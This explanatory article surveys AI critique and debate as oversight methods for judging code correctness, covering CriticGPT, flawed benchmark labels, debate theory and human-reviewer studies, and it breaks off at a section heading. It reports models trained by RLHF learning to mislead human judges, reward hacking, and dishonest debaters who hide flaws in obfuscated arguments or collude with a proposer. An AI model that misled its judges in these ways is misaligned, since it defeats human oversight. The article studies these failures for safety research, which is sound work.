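# AI critique and debate for checking whether code is correct

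## What does it mean to check code with the help of AI critics?

AI critique and debate are methods for deciding whether a program is correct when the person or model deciding cannot reliably tell alone. One AI model, the proposer, writes the program, and another, the critic, reports any faults it finds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the program and the arguments about it, then accepts or rejects the program. The methods come from AI safety research, which uses them to test whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves by having other systems look for mistakes.

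### Programs, specifications and tests

A program turns inputs into outputs. Its specification describes what it should do, often in no more than a paragraph of ordinary language. A bug is a point where the program departs from the specification, and a counterexample is an input that exposes a bug. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected results. A computer runs the program on each input, and the program passes if every result matches.

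McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give a small example that will do for most of what follows. A user asked ChatGPT, the assistant made by OpenAI, for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory named /safedir. The answer checked whether the path starts with the directory's name. In simplified form:

```python
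def open_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full_path)
```

Suppose the test suite checks that the function opens /safedir/notes.txt and refuses to open /etc/passwd. The function passes both tests but is still wrong. It also opens /safedir-private/salaries.txt, which is outside the permitted directory, because that path starts with /safedir too. That path is a counterexample the tests don't cover.

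Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put the general point in terms of sets. Write B(T) for the behaviour that the test suite checks, B(P) for the behaviour that the task description requires, and B(G) for the behaviour of a correct reference solution. In a well-formed task,

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

Passing the tests shows that a program agrees with the task only on B(T), so it can still have bugs anywhere in B(P) outside B(T). Tests can also fail a correct program, because the reference solution reflects choices that the description leaves open. For instance, the request above does not specify how the function should refuse a file. Raising an error and returning nothing would both satisfy it, but a test based on a solution that does one would fail a program that does the other.

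### Why a judge's mistakes matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People rate a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the ratings. Under either method, the model learns to produce more of whatever the rater approves, including faulty programs if the rater accepts them.

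Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treat accepting a wrong program as a worse mistake than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a correct program only withholds a reward. Withholding a reward can also do harm, since many training methods compare several answers to the same problem and would favor a faulty program that was rewarded over a correct one that wasn't. Still, rejecting a correct program does not by itself teach a model to write bugs.

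In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the effect in real people. They gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes per program to decide whether it solved a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises. The students could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers imitated that habit with a training reward that gave a program 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

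After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but correctness on the full APPS suites, which average 34 tests per problem, barely improved. The students accepted 47.9% of its incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test a student devised. When the researchers instead rewarded success on the full suite, correctness improved, and the model's incorrect programs misled people far less often.

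Those numbers are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the study's code and found what they regard as major bugs. They report that the programming set-up cut off roughly a third of the prompts before the model saw the whole problem. It also limited answers to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. They retrained a model only on a reading-comprehension version of the experiment, where fixing the bugs reversed the result. Accuracy rose to 72%, and the reward hacking, meaning a rising reward without better answers, disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The direction of the effect on code therefore remains plausible, but its size is unknown.

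### Four ways to arrange the judging

Scalable oversight is the search for ways around this problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as methods that could let people evaluate AI output effectively even after direct checking has become too difficult or costly for experts. Four arrangements matter for code. In each, the judge sees the specification and the program and must decide whether the program is correct.

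**The judge alone.** The judge gets no help, so to reject the /safedir function it must come up with a path like /safedir-private/salaries.txt on its own. Elasky and colleagues consider this the closest match to ordinary RLAIF, in which a model grades an answer directly. They distinguish it from asking the judge to solve the problem, which measures how hard the problem is and doesn't involve judging a program.

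In **consultancy**, the proposer defends its work and no critic answers. It might point out that the function first converts the path to an absolute one, so a path such as /safedir/../etc/passwd cannot get through. This is true but beside the point, and a judge who finds it reassuring may stop checking the code. In some earlier experiments, researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend, which could force it to argue for one it would not have endorsed. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, where the proposer defends the solution it wrote, because this makes a fairer baseline.

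In a single critique, a critic reads the program and sends the judge one report. In the example from McAleese and colleagues, the critic objected that a user could defeat the check with a similarly named directory, such as /safedir-private, or with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. It recommended a different Python function, os.path.commonpath, or a more robust method. The judge no longer has to find the counterexample but still has to test it, because the critic's advice can be incomplete. The recommended function compares whole directory names, so it would catch /safedir-private, but a symbolic link would still get through unless the program resolved links first. In the version that Elasky and colleagues use, the critic may also report that it agrees with the program.

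In a **debate with rebuttals**, the proposer and the critic both address the judge, and each then answers the other. For example, the proposer might reply that no directory called /safedir-private exists on the server, and the critic might respond that the specification doesn't guarantee this. Elasky and colleagues run two rounds of speeches after the proposer has written its program. Both sides speak at once in each round, so neither sees the other's latest speech before giving its own, and neither may change position. Other debate experiments assign two debaters to opposite answers from the start, which makes the debate more adversarial and requires one side to argue for something false.

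### Scoring the verdicts

In the code experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the strongest proposer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, solved 73.7% of the problems on its own, or about 74 in every 100. A judge who accepts every program it writes is therefore right about 74% of the time without catching a single faulty one. The table compares that judge with an imaginary one who does some checking.

| | Accepts everything | Checks |
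|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, of 74 | 74 | 56 |
| Incorrect programs accepted, of 26 | 26 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 31% |
| Incorrect share of all accepted programs | 26% | 12.5% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two judges. The false acceptance rate (papers often write "false positive rate") is the share of incorrect programs that a judge calls correct. The last row matters for training because accepted programs earn a reward. The judge who checks improves on this row but also rejects 18 correct programs. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, a disputed measure that gives the correct and incorrect classes equal weight, so that a judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict.

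A false alarm, also called a hallucinated bug, is a critic's report of a fault that does not exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that false alarms could mislead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The judge may prevent this by investigating the report and dismissing it. A false alarm can also lead to the right verdict. Suppose the critic claims that /safedir/../etc/passwd gets past the function above. The claim is false, because converting the path to an absolute path removes the dots. A judge who believes the claim will correctly reject the program, but the real hole will go unnoticed. Someone scoring only the verdict would count this as a success. Recchia and colleagues complain that most oversight experiments are scored this way, with far less attention to whether the judge found the actual flaw, and they doubt that such successes will carry over to new problems.

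### How far can the ground truth be trusted?

Researchers like to use code because they can run a test suite to get the ground truth, the label against which they score each verdict. In ordinary work, anyone with a complete test suite would just run it. The experiments hide the results from the judge to measure how accurate its verdicts are without them. Elasky and colleagues are interested in fields such as experimental design, which have no equivalent of a test suite. Checking code is also useful in itself, because coding is one of the most economically important uses of AI assistants.

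All of this depends on the labels. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, give a strict definition of a valid task: every solution that satisfies the instruction passes, and every other solution fails. Two rates measure how close a test suite comes, and *AetherCode* (2025) defines them as follows:

- true positive rate = correct solutions that pass ÷ all correct solutions
- true negative rate = incorrect solutions that fail ÷ all incorrect solutions

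Many of the problems in this research come from competitive programming, but competition sites keep their official tests secret, so the makers of data sets have to create their own. A popular data set called CodeContests got many of its tests by mutation, which means altering existing inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found that random alterations rarely produce the awkward cases that break a wrong program, and that they can produce inputs the problem forbids. For example, if a problem asks for an ordering of tasks and forbids circular dependencies, a mutated input that contains one has no right answer, so a correct program may fail. Wang and colleagues had one AI agent write programs that generate test inputs and another write programs that check those inputs against the problem's rules. They then evaluated the resulting test suites on 1.72 million contestants'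 submissions already labeled pass or fail.

The new tests were better, but they still pass roughly one incorrect solution in ten. *CodeContests-O* (2026) puts the true negative rate at 81.52% for the original CodeContests and 89.35% for the enlarged CodeContests+ suites. Elasky and colleagues ran their code debates on CodeContests+. If the same rate held for the 26 faulty programs in the example above, two or three of them would be labeled "correct", and a critic who exposed the real bug in one would be penalized. AetherCode added expert curation to automatic generation and reached 100% on both the true positive and true negative rates for the solutions its makers had collected, but a program with a new kind of bug might still pass.

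Elasky and colleagues chose CodeContests+ by elimination, because most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or too noisily labelled. They dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and the mathematics set OMNI-Math because the labels were too often wrong. (Wen and colleagues used the APPS test suites as their standard of correctness.) In an early experiment on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python tasks with an average of 5.6 tests each, debate appeared to do serious harm. The judge's false acceptance rate reached 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the proposed program. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this result to the benchmark.

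Some tasks have tests that no correct program can pass. In task 120, the specification asks for a series whose length matches the number of days in a date range, including both end dates. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test expects nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them. The programs failed the test, so the scoring counted a false acceptance against the judge, even though it had read the specification correctly. In task 258, the programs must read a constant that the test file never defines, so every solution crashes. Task 939 expects three files named "txt" in the same place, which no file system allows.

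Their audit flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks, or 57%. The researchers found 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests weak enough for a trivial program to pass, with some tasks having more than one of these defects. These findings call for caution because the explanation came after a disappointing result, language models did much of the reviewing, and the researchers checked those models against a stronger one on only five transcripts. But the audit independently rediscovered nine of ten publicly reported bugs, and anyone can verify the individual cases. Elasky and colleagues add that such defects harm debate more than consultancy, because a critic gains by pointing to a test that the program will fail, even when the test is wrong.

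Larger benchmarks, built from real repairs to open-source software, have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models had often failed them. Of these, 59.4% had material flaws. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a valid repair that uses any other name fails. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the percentage does not apply to the whole set, but it still amounts to about 82 flawed tasks in the 500. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken.

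Dan and colleagues then overhauled SWE-Bench Pro, repairing or removing 480 tasks, or 66% of the total. That figure overstates the number of wrong labels, because for 223 of those tasks the only specific change was to the grading files. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that was not in the instruction. They classed only 34 tasks as having insufficient tests. In one of these, the tests covered only the error paths of a new data cache, so a cache that stored nothing and never found anything passed.

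Yao and colleagues found weak tests to be a bigger problem than that count suggests. They took 4,487 programs that had passed the tests on five benchmarks, including the two just described, and had an AI agent look for a requirement that each program violated. The agent had to demonstrate the violation with a new test that the reference solution passed and the program failed, and a second agent rejected any test that went beyond the task description. In all, 1,545 of the programs (34.4%) failed a test that met both conditions. One program that was supposed to produce a smaller compressed file did so by cutting off the end, which made the file impossible to open. It had passed the official test because that test compared only the lengths.

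One count is of tasks and the other is of attempts, but the difference in method probably matters too. Dan and colleagues used two audits to flag suspect tasks. One compared instructions with tests without running any code, and the other examined only failed runs. Neither looked at incorrect programs that had passed, which make gaps in a test suite easier to see. The figure from Yao and colleagues is also biased, because they re-examined only programs that had passed, so correct programs that a bad test had rejected still counted as failures.

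*CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after an audit of its own tasks and tests, and 170 labels (9.0%) changed, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the overall pass rate hardly changed, and the errors would matter little to a reader interested only in how well a model writes code. They matter more in an experiment on critics and judges, which compares each verdict with the label of one particular program. A critic or judge that is right about a mislabelled program is marked wrong, even if the label errors cancel out in the average.

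## Why might a fault be easier to show than correctness?

Yao and colleagues overturned 1,545 passing grades by finding, for each program, a new test that it failed. No single test could have confirmed a passing grade, because correctness is a claim about every input. Write P(x) for the output of program P on input x, and S(x, y) for the statement that the specification allows output y on input x. Then:

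- P is correct if S(x, P(x)) holds for every x.
- P is incorrect if S(x, P(x)) fails for at least one x.

A critic can show that code is faulty by naming one input on which it fails. This is the main reason to expect that a critic could help a judge who is weaker than the proposer.

### One input against all inputs

The single path /safedir-private/salaries.txt is enough to show that the /safedir function has a fault. Anyone who doubts that the function opens this file can create it and run the code.

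The proposer has no equally simple way to show that the function is correct. Even testing it on every directory name of 20 lower-case letters would take about 600 billion years at a billion tests a second, because there are 26^20 such names, or about 2 × 10^28. So the proposer has to argue instead. It might argue, wrongly, that every path the function accepts must lie inside the permitted directory because the function refuses any path that doesn't begin with that directory's name. This sounds plausible and covers all inputs, but a path can begin with the name and continue with "-private". If the function checked for "/safedir/", with a closing slash, nearly the same argument would be sound (leaving symbolic links aside). A judge has to read closely to tell the good argument from the bad one, but can check the counterexample just by running it.

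A counterexample may be hard to find even when it is easy to check. For example, a program with a back door that opens for one secret password may misbehave on exactly one of 2^d possible inputs. A critic that can only run the program learns almost nothing until it tries that input. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses functions like this to prove that picking the more accurate of two black boxes can take on the order of 2^d queries, which is about 1.8 × 10^19 for d = 64. A critic of code can usually read the source as well, and can see the /safedir bug there without searching through inputs. How often AI critics find the inputs that matter has to be measured.

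A judge learns less from a critic's failure to find a counterexample than from a counterexample. Suppose that 26 of 100 programs are faulty, as with the strongest proposer that Elasky and colleagues tested. The judge runs every counterexample the critic offers, rejects the false ones, and accepts every program that has no valid counterexample. If the critic finds a valid counterexample for half of the faulty programs, the judge accepts 87 programs, of which 13 (15%) are faulty. If the critic finds one for 90% of the faulty programs, only about 3% of the accepted programs are faulty.

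### What the judge still has to know

A counterexample consists of an input and a claim that the program's output for it is wrong. The judge can run the program to get the output, but needs another way to know what the output should have been. Software testers call a source of this information an oracle, and they call the frequent lack of one the oracle problem.

The user's request is enough to judge the case of /safedir-private/salaries.txt, provided the judge knows that a directory's name ends at the slash. Symbolic links, which the critic in McAleese and colleagues' example also raised, are harder to judge. Suppose /safedir/latest is a link to /etc/passwd. The path lies inside the permitted directory, but the file the function opens does not. A security reviewer would probably call this a vulnerability, while an administrator who had put the link there on purpose might want it to work.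 Running the program again won't settle whether this is a fault, because everyone already agrees about what the program does.

Sometimes the specification is clear but the judge doesn't know the correct output. Suppose a program should count the prime numbers from 1 to N but wrongly includes 1. For N = 1,048,576 it returns 82,026. The right answer is 82,025, but few judges would know that. A sensible critic would instead choose N = 10, where the program returns 5 and the judge can list the four primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. A small input won't expose every bug. A counter that overflows, for instance, fails only when the numbers get large.

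*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate as a way of supervising AI, uses prime counting to show a way round this. The proposer must give a count for each half of the range as well as the total. To defend the faulty program, it would claim 43,391 primes up to 524,288 and 38,635 above that, and the judge would check that these add up to 82,026. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits one number remains, here 1, and the proposer has to claim that 1 is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and checked one number, without needing to know the correct total.

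### Halving a dispute about a run

The same method works on the run of a program, whatever the program computes. At any moment the computer is in some state, meaning the contents of its memory and registers, and each step turns one state into the next. Suppose two parties run the same program on the same input for 1,048,576 steps and report different outputs. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, set out how a referee with little computing power can decide between them. In outline:

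1. The referee asks both parties for the state at the halfway point, after step 524,288.
2. If their answers match, the parties diverged later, so the dispute moves to the second half. If the answers differ, it moves to the first half.
3. The referee repeats this on the remaining stretch, which always begins with a state the parties agree on and ends with one they don't.
4. When a single step is left, the referee carries it out and compares the result with what the parties claimed.

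Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, this takes 20 rounds. A run of a billion steps would take 30.

A full state may be far too big to send, so the parties send a short hash of it, which in practice no two different states share. They build the hash as a tree, hashing each word of memory, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. To prove what one word contains, a party supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or 30 hashes for a memory of about a billion words. The referee can then replay the disputed step from the few words it uses. The referee's total work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the size of the memory.

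*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) developed this approach, which it called refereed delegation of computation, for clients who rent computing power from servers they don't trust. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most of them to be honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a working prototype for Windows programs. *Refereed Learning* traces the underlying idea, a weak verifier who listens to competing provers, to work by Feige and colleagues in 1988.

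The method requires two honest parties to get identical results down to the last bit, or the referee will treat an innocent difference as a lie. This was a problem for *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to training neural networks. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order, but it slows a one-billion-parameter model by around 60%. They also point out that if every party is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong output. The equivalent in code review is a critic that misses the same faults as the proposer, or colludes with it.

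The judge can settle most disputes about what a program does on a given input by running the program. Halving is useful when a rerun needs more computing power than the judge has, as in Verde, or when the steps are judgements that no computer can carry out, such as whether a line in an argument about the code follows from the lines before it. AI debate mainly deals with steps of this second kind.

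### What the 2018 theory says and assumes

Irving, Christiano and Amodei don't cite the delegation work. They came to debate while studying amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for a model to answer. In their debate game, two models take turns making short statements to a human judge, and training rewards each for winning. The method depends on a claim they call empirical, that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

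To see what debate could achieve in principle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The paper then analyzes which questions this judge can settle as the number of moves in the debate increases.

| Moves | What happens | Example from code |
|---|---|---|
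| 0 | The judge answers alone | Does P give the right output on this input? |
| 1 | One model offers something and the judge checks it | Is there an input on which P is wrong? |
| 2 | One model offers something, the other replies, and the judge checks | Is there a program that is right on every input? |
| Many | The models keep alternating | Who wins a long game such as Go? |

The examples from code depend on the judge being able to check a single output quickly. In a two-move debate, the proposer writes a program, the critic picks an input, and the judge looks at the output. If a correct program exists, a perfect proposer writes it, and the critic can't pick an input that wins.

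When the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, every such problem has a fast judge before whom the side with the right answer wins if both sides play perfectly. This holds even for computations far too long for the judge to repeat, which the debaters can halve as described above.

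The theorem relies heavily on the assumptions that the judge never makes a mistake and the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". They also say the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Halving also requires every step to be deterministic. If a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the "random" events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. For a program that uses random numbers, the parties can fix the random seed in advance, though Irving and colleagues doubt that practical models could learn to play well under that rule if the process is chaotic.

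Suppose a critic says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is a particular lemma on page 1,729. The debate then narrows to one small inference, which may contain many terms the human judge doesn't know. A judge with basic mathematics may still be able to tell whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

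Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment used images, not code. A small neural network acted as judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. They think this is probably because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An empty spot where an 8 would have ink is a counterexample to the claim that the digit is an 8, but the honest player could not reveal it.

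### What the honest side has to compute

An honest debater with unlimited computing power might win only by searching through every possible answer, which no real model can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) design protocols that an honest debater can follow with limited computing power. They prove that if a problem has a clear-cut answer and solving it on its own takes T steps, the honest side can win with work on the order of T log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Human judges answer only a fixed number of questions, however large T is. For T = 1,048,576, T log₂ T is about 21 million, so the honest side does roughly 20 times the original work, up to a constant factor.

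In one of their protocols, which doesn't use halving, the first debater writes out the whole computation, the second names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it depends on. In a code review, the proposer might write a long argument that each function does what it should. The critic might then claim that line 212 of the argument does not follow, and the judge would read only that line and the lines it cites.

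People don't always agree about whether a line follows, so the paper also covers human answers that vary. This case needs the extra assumption that small changes in the answers change the final verdict only slightly. That is true of the average of a yes-or-no survey, but not of a verdict that depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, because one wrong answer would flip it. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of the verdict's sensitivity to the answers, and the protocol saves effort only if that sensitivity is well below the square root of T.

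Code reviews may often fail that condition. Suppose a reviewer approves a program only if all 1,000 lines of an argument pass. If the probability that people accept each line drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all 1,000 pass drops from 100% to 37%. Because such a small change in the individual answers has a large effect on the verdict, the theorem for varying answers doesn't reduce the work of checking here. The stronger result still holds if every line has a clear answer, so a critic has good reason to steer disputes towards things the judge can run.

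Both results assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. Without the second assumption, a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw would take the honest debater impossibly long to find.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how much of the record the judge has to read. It treats the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate is in dispute and three for its value and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits. This number can't be much lower,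 since any function that depends on all n of its input bits needs at least log₂ n.

For code review, the theorem shows less than the title suggests. A logic gate has a fixed rule that anyone can look up, but a reviewer deciding whether line 212 follows needs to know what the program is for and how its libraries behave. The count of 23 bits doesn't include that information.

### One run or every input

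Halving the dispute settles what a program does on one input. If the proposer claimed that the function refuses /safedir-private/salaries.txt, the dispute would narrow to the step that compares the start of the path with "/safedir", and the proposer would lose. If the function did refuse that file, the judge would still not know what it does with other paths.

In principle the parties could treat the check of all inputs as one run that tries each input in turn and compares the output with the specification, but that run would be too long for anyone to compute. With 64-bit inputs and 2^20 steps per input, it would have 2^84 steps. A judge could manage the 84 rounds of halving needed to narrow a dispute to one step, but to answer truthfully in the first round, the honest side would have to know the state after 2^83 steps. A guarantee that honest work stays close to T therefore doesn't help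 when T is 2^84.

Canetti and colleagues face the same obstacle in *Refereed Learning*. Their protocol compares two models over all 2^d inputs, using repeated halving so the verifier can check sums over the whole set. The verifier consults the ground truth only once and does a modest amount of work. The provers may need time exponential in d, which the paper proves is unavoidable if they can only run the models as black boxes. They can be fast in special cases, such as when each model depends on just a few input bits and everyone knows which ones.

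A critic can refute a claim about all inputs to a real program by naming one input where it fails, and any further argument is then about a single run. The proposer needs a proof to establish the claim, and a longer debate can't replace it.

### When a proof can replace the critic

A proof covers every input by reasoning about the code instead of running it. The flawed argument for the /safedir function was an attempt at a proof, and the judge had difficulty spotting the gap. Proof checkers, such as Lean, are programs that remove this difficulty by accepting a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proposer supplies a proof that the checker accepts, the judge doesn't need to trust the proposer or understand the reasoning, and a critic has no gap in the reasoning to look for. The proposer has to find the proof, which may be very hard.

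The checker can only confirm the statement it receives, and someone has to translate the user's request into that statement. Here are two attempts for the file-opening function:

- **Statement A:** whenever the function opens a path, the path begins with the characters "/safedir".
- **Statement B:** whenever the function opens a path, the first directory in the path is exactly "safedir".

The faulty function satisfies statement A because whoever wrote the statement made the same mistake as whoever wrote the code. A short proof would pass the checker, and the salaries would still be readable. The function does not satisfy statement B, so no proof that it does can exist. But a function that refuses every file would satisfy B, so the specification also has to say that files inside the directory must open. Neither statement covers symbolic links, and one that did would have to describe how the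 file system resolves them. If one model wrote both the statement and the program, and training rewarded it whenever the checker accepted the proof, training would favour weak statements like A.

A formal statement can differ from the one people have in mind, as an example from mathematics shows. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used Lean to check their theorem about varying human answers. The protocol in the Lean version differs from the printed one in a few details. It takes its random numbers from outside instead of having the two debaters generate them jointly, and some of the constants are different. The paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the formal constants. Lean's check covers only the formal version, so a reader who wants to use the printed protocol has to judge whether the differences matter.

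Once a proof has been checked, a critic can examine the specification instead of the program, looking for a case where the formal statement allows something the user would not want. For statement A, /safedir-private/salaries.txt is such a case. The judge can see the problem without reading the proof, but must know that the user wanted that file kept private.

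## Do AI critics help people identify incorrect programs?

A valid counterexample is useful only if the judge understands and believes it, and theory can't predict how often people will. Experiments with human reviewers have measured both how many real faults people list and how often they reach the right verdict on a program. These can differ. Suppose a reviewer of the /safedir function complains that it has no comments and opens files only for reading. Both complaints are true, but the reviewer could still approve the function even though it exposes the salaries. There is fairly good evidence that AI critics help people list more faults, but little evidence that they help people reach the right verdict. The most direct test of whether they improve verdicts found no significant benefit.

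### How people do without a critic

The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had no critic, so their results give a baseline. They misjudged 31.3% of programs from the original model and 45.7% from the model after RLHF training, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The interface blocked copying, so nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

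One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked at the banknotes of the previous two customers even when only one customer had come before, and the students easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious flaw, and it passed all five tests that a student wrote for it. In another case, a student was certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the APPS suite.

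The students' verdicts correlated more with one another (0.63) than with the results of the full test suite (0.49). People who write similar simple tests tend to miss similar bugs, so a second human opinion may add less than one would hope. A critic that checks other cases might add more. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of critique and debate haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors like these.

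The students misjudged nearly half of the trained model's programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's objections to the training set-up, such as that it cut some prompts short, concern why those programs were so hard to judge and don't change that result.

### CriticGPT and longer lists of faults

In a 2024 study, McAleese and colleagues gave code reviewers a critic called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of critiques. Current models are far stronger. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of the time.

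The code came from ChatGPT's answers to real requests and contained either natural or planted bugs. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a person rating the answer had already noticed. To plant bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs are closer to what reviewers meet in practice, but they exclude every bug the original rater missed, which is the kind a critic most needs to find.

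Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same answer without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a false alarm or a nitpick (a true but trivial complaint). In its critique of the /safedir function, CriticGPT also objected that the code opened files only for reading, which could matter to some users but is minor next to the security hole.

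Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller on natural bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 62.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points at the 95% level.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why they did worse. The main reason was that contractors working alone made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the particular Python library, and some planted bugs were hard to find. The researchers think it "surely possible" to find people who could beat the models, but the contractors in the study were the people whose ratings went into training ChatGPT.

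In a further condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. For natural bugs, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques that cover all serious problems | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Nitpicks and false alarms | Fewest | Most | In between |

People with the critic therefore covered far more problems than people without it, but no more than the critic alone. They helped by removing bad comments. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often wrote new ones. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, about the same as for CriticGPT alone, so removing false alarms did not make the critiques noticeably more popular.

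The number of false alarms matters because a critic can find more bugs by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug but also to include a made-up one. They could adjust this balance by changing how strongly their system favoured long critiques. At the same level of coverage, the human teams produced fewer spurious claims than any setting of the model alone. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process for each setting.

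All the programs in these comparisons contained a known bug, so a judge who rejected everything would have been right every time. The results therefore can't show whether CriticGPT would lead people to reject correct programs. The preferences are also a weak guide to accuracy, because raters without a description of the bug often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique caught the known bug, so the count of known bugs caught is more reliable.

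### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

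The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the critic was four times as good as a second rater. The 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers in the check, while the 24% is a share of only those the critic flagged. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, it would have exposed problems in 24% of 25%, or 6% of the total, the same as the second raters. It would still have saved work by narrowing down which answers people needed to check.

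Most of these answers contained no code, so the result is mainly evidence about critique in general. There was also no test suite to check the ratings against. The contractors read an argument that the answer was bad before rating it, and the argument may have persuaded some of them to mark down a good answer.

### An experiment with professional reviewers

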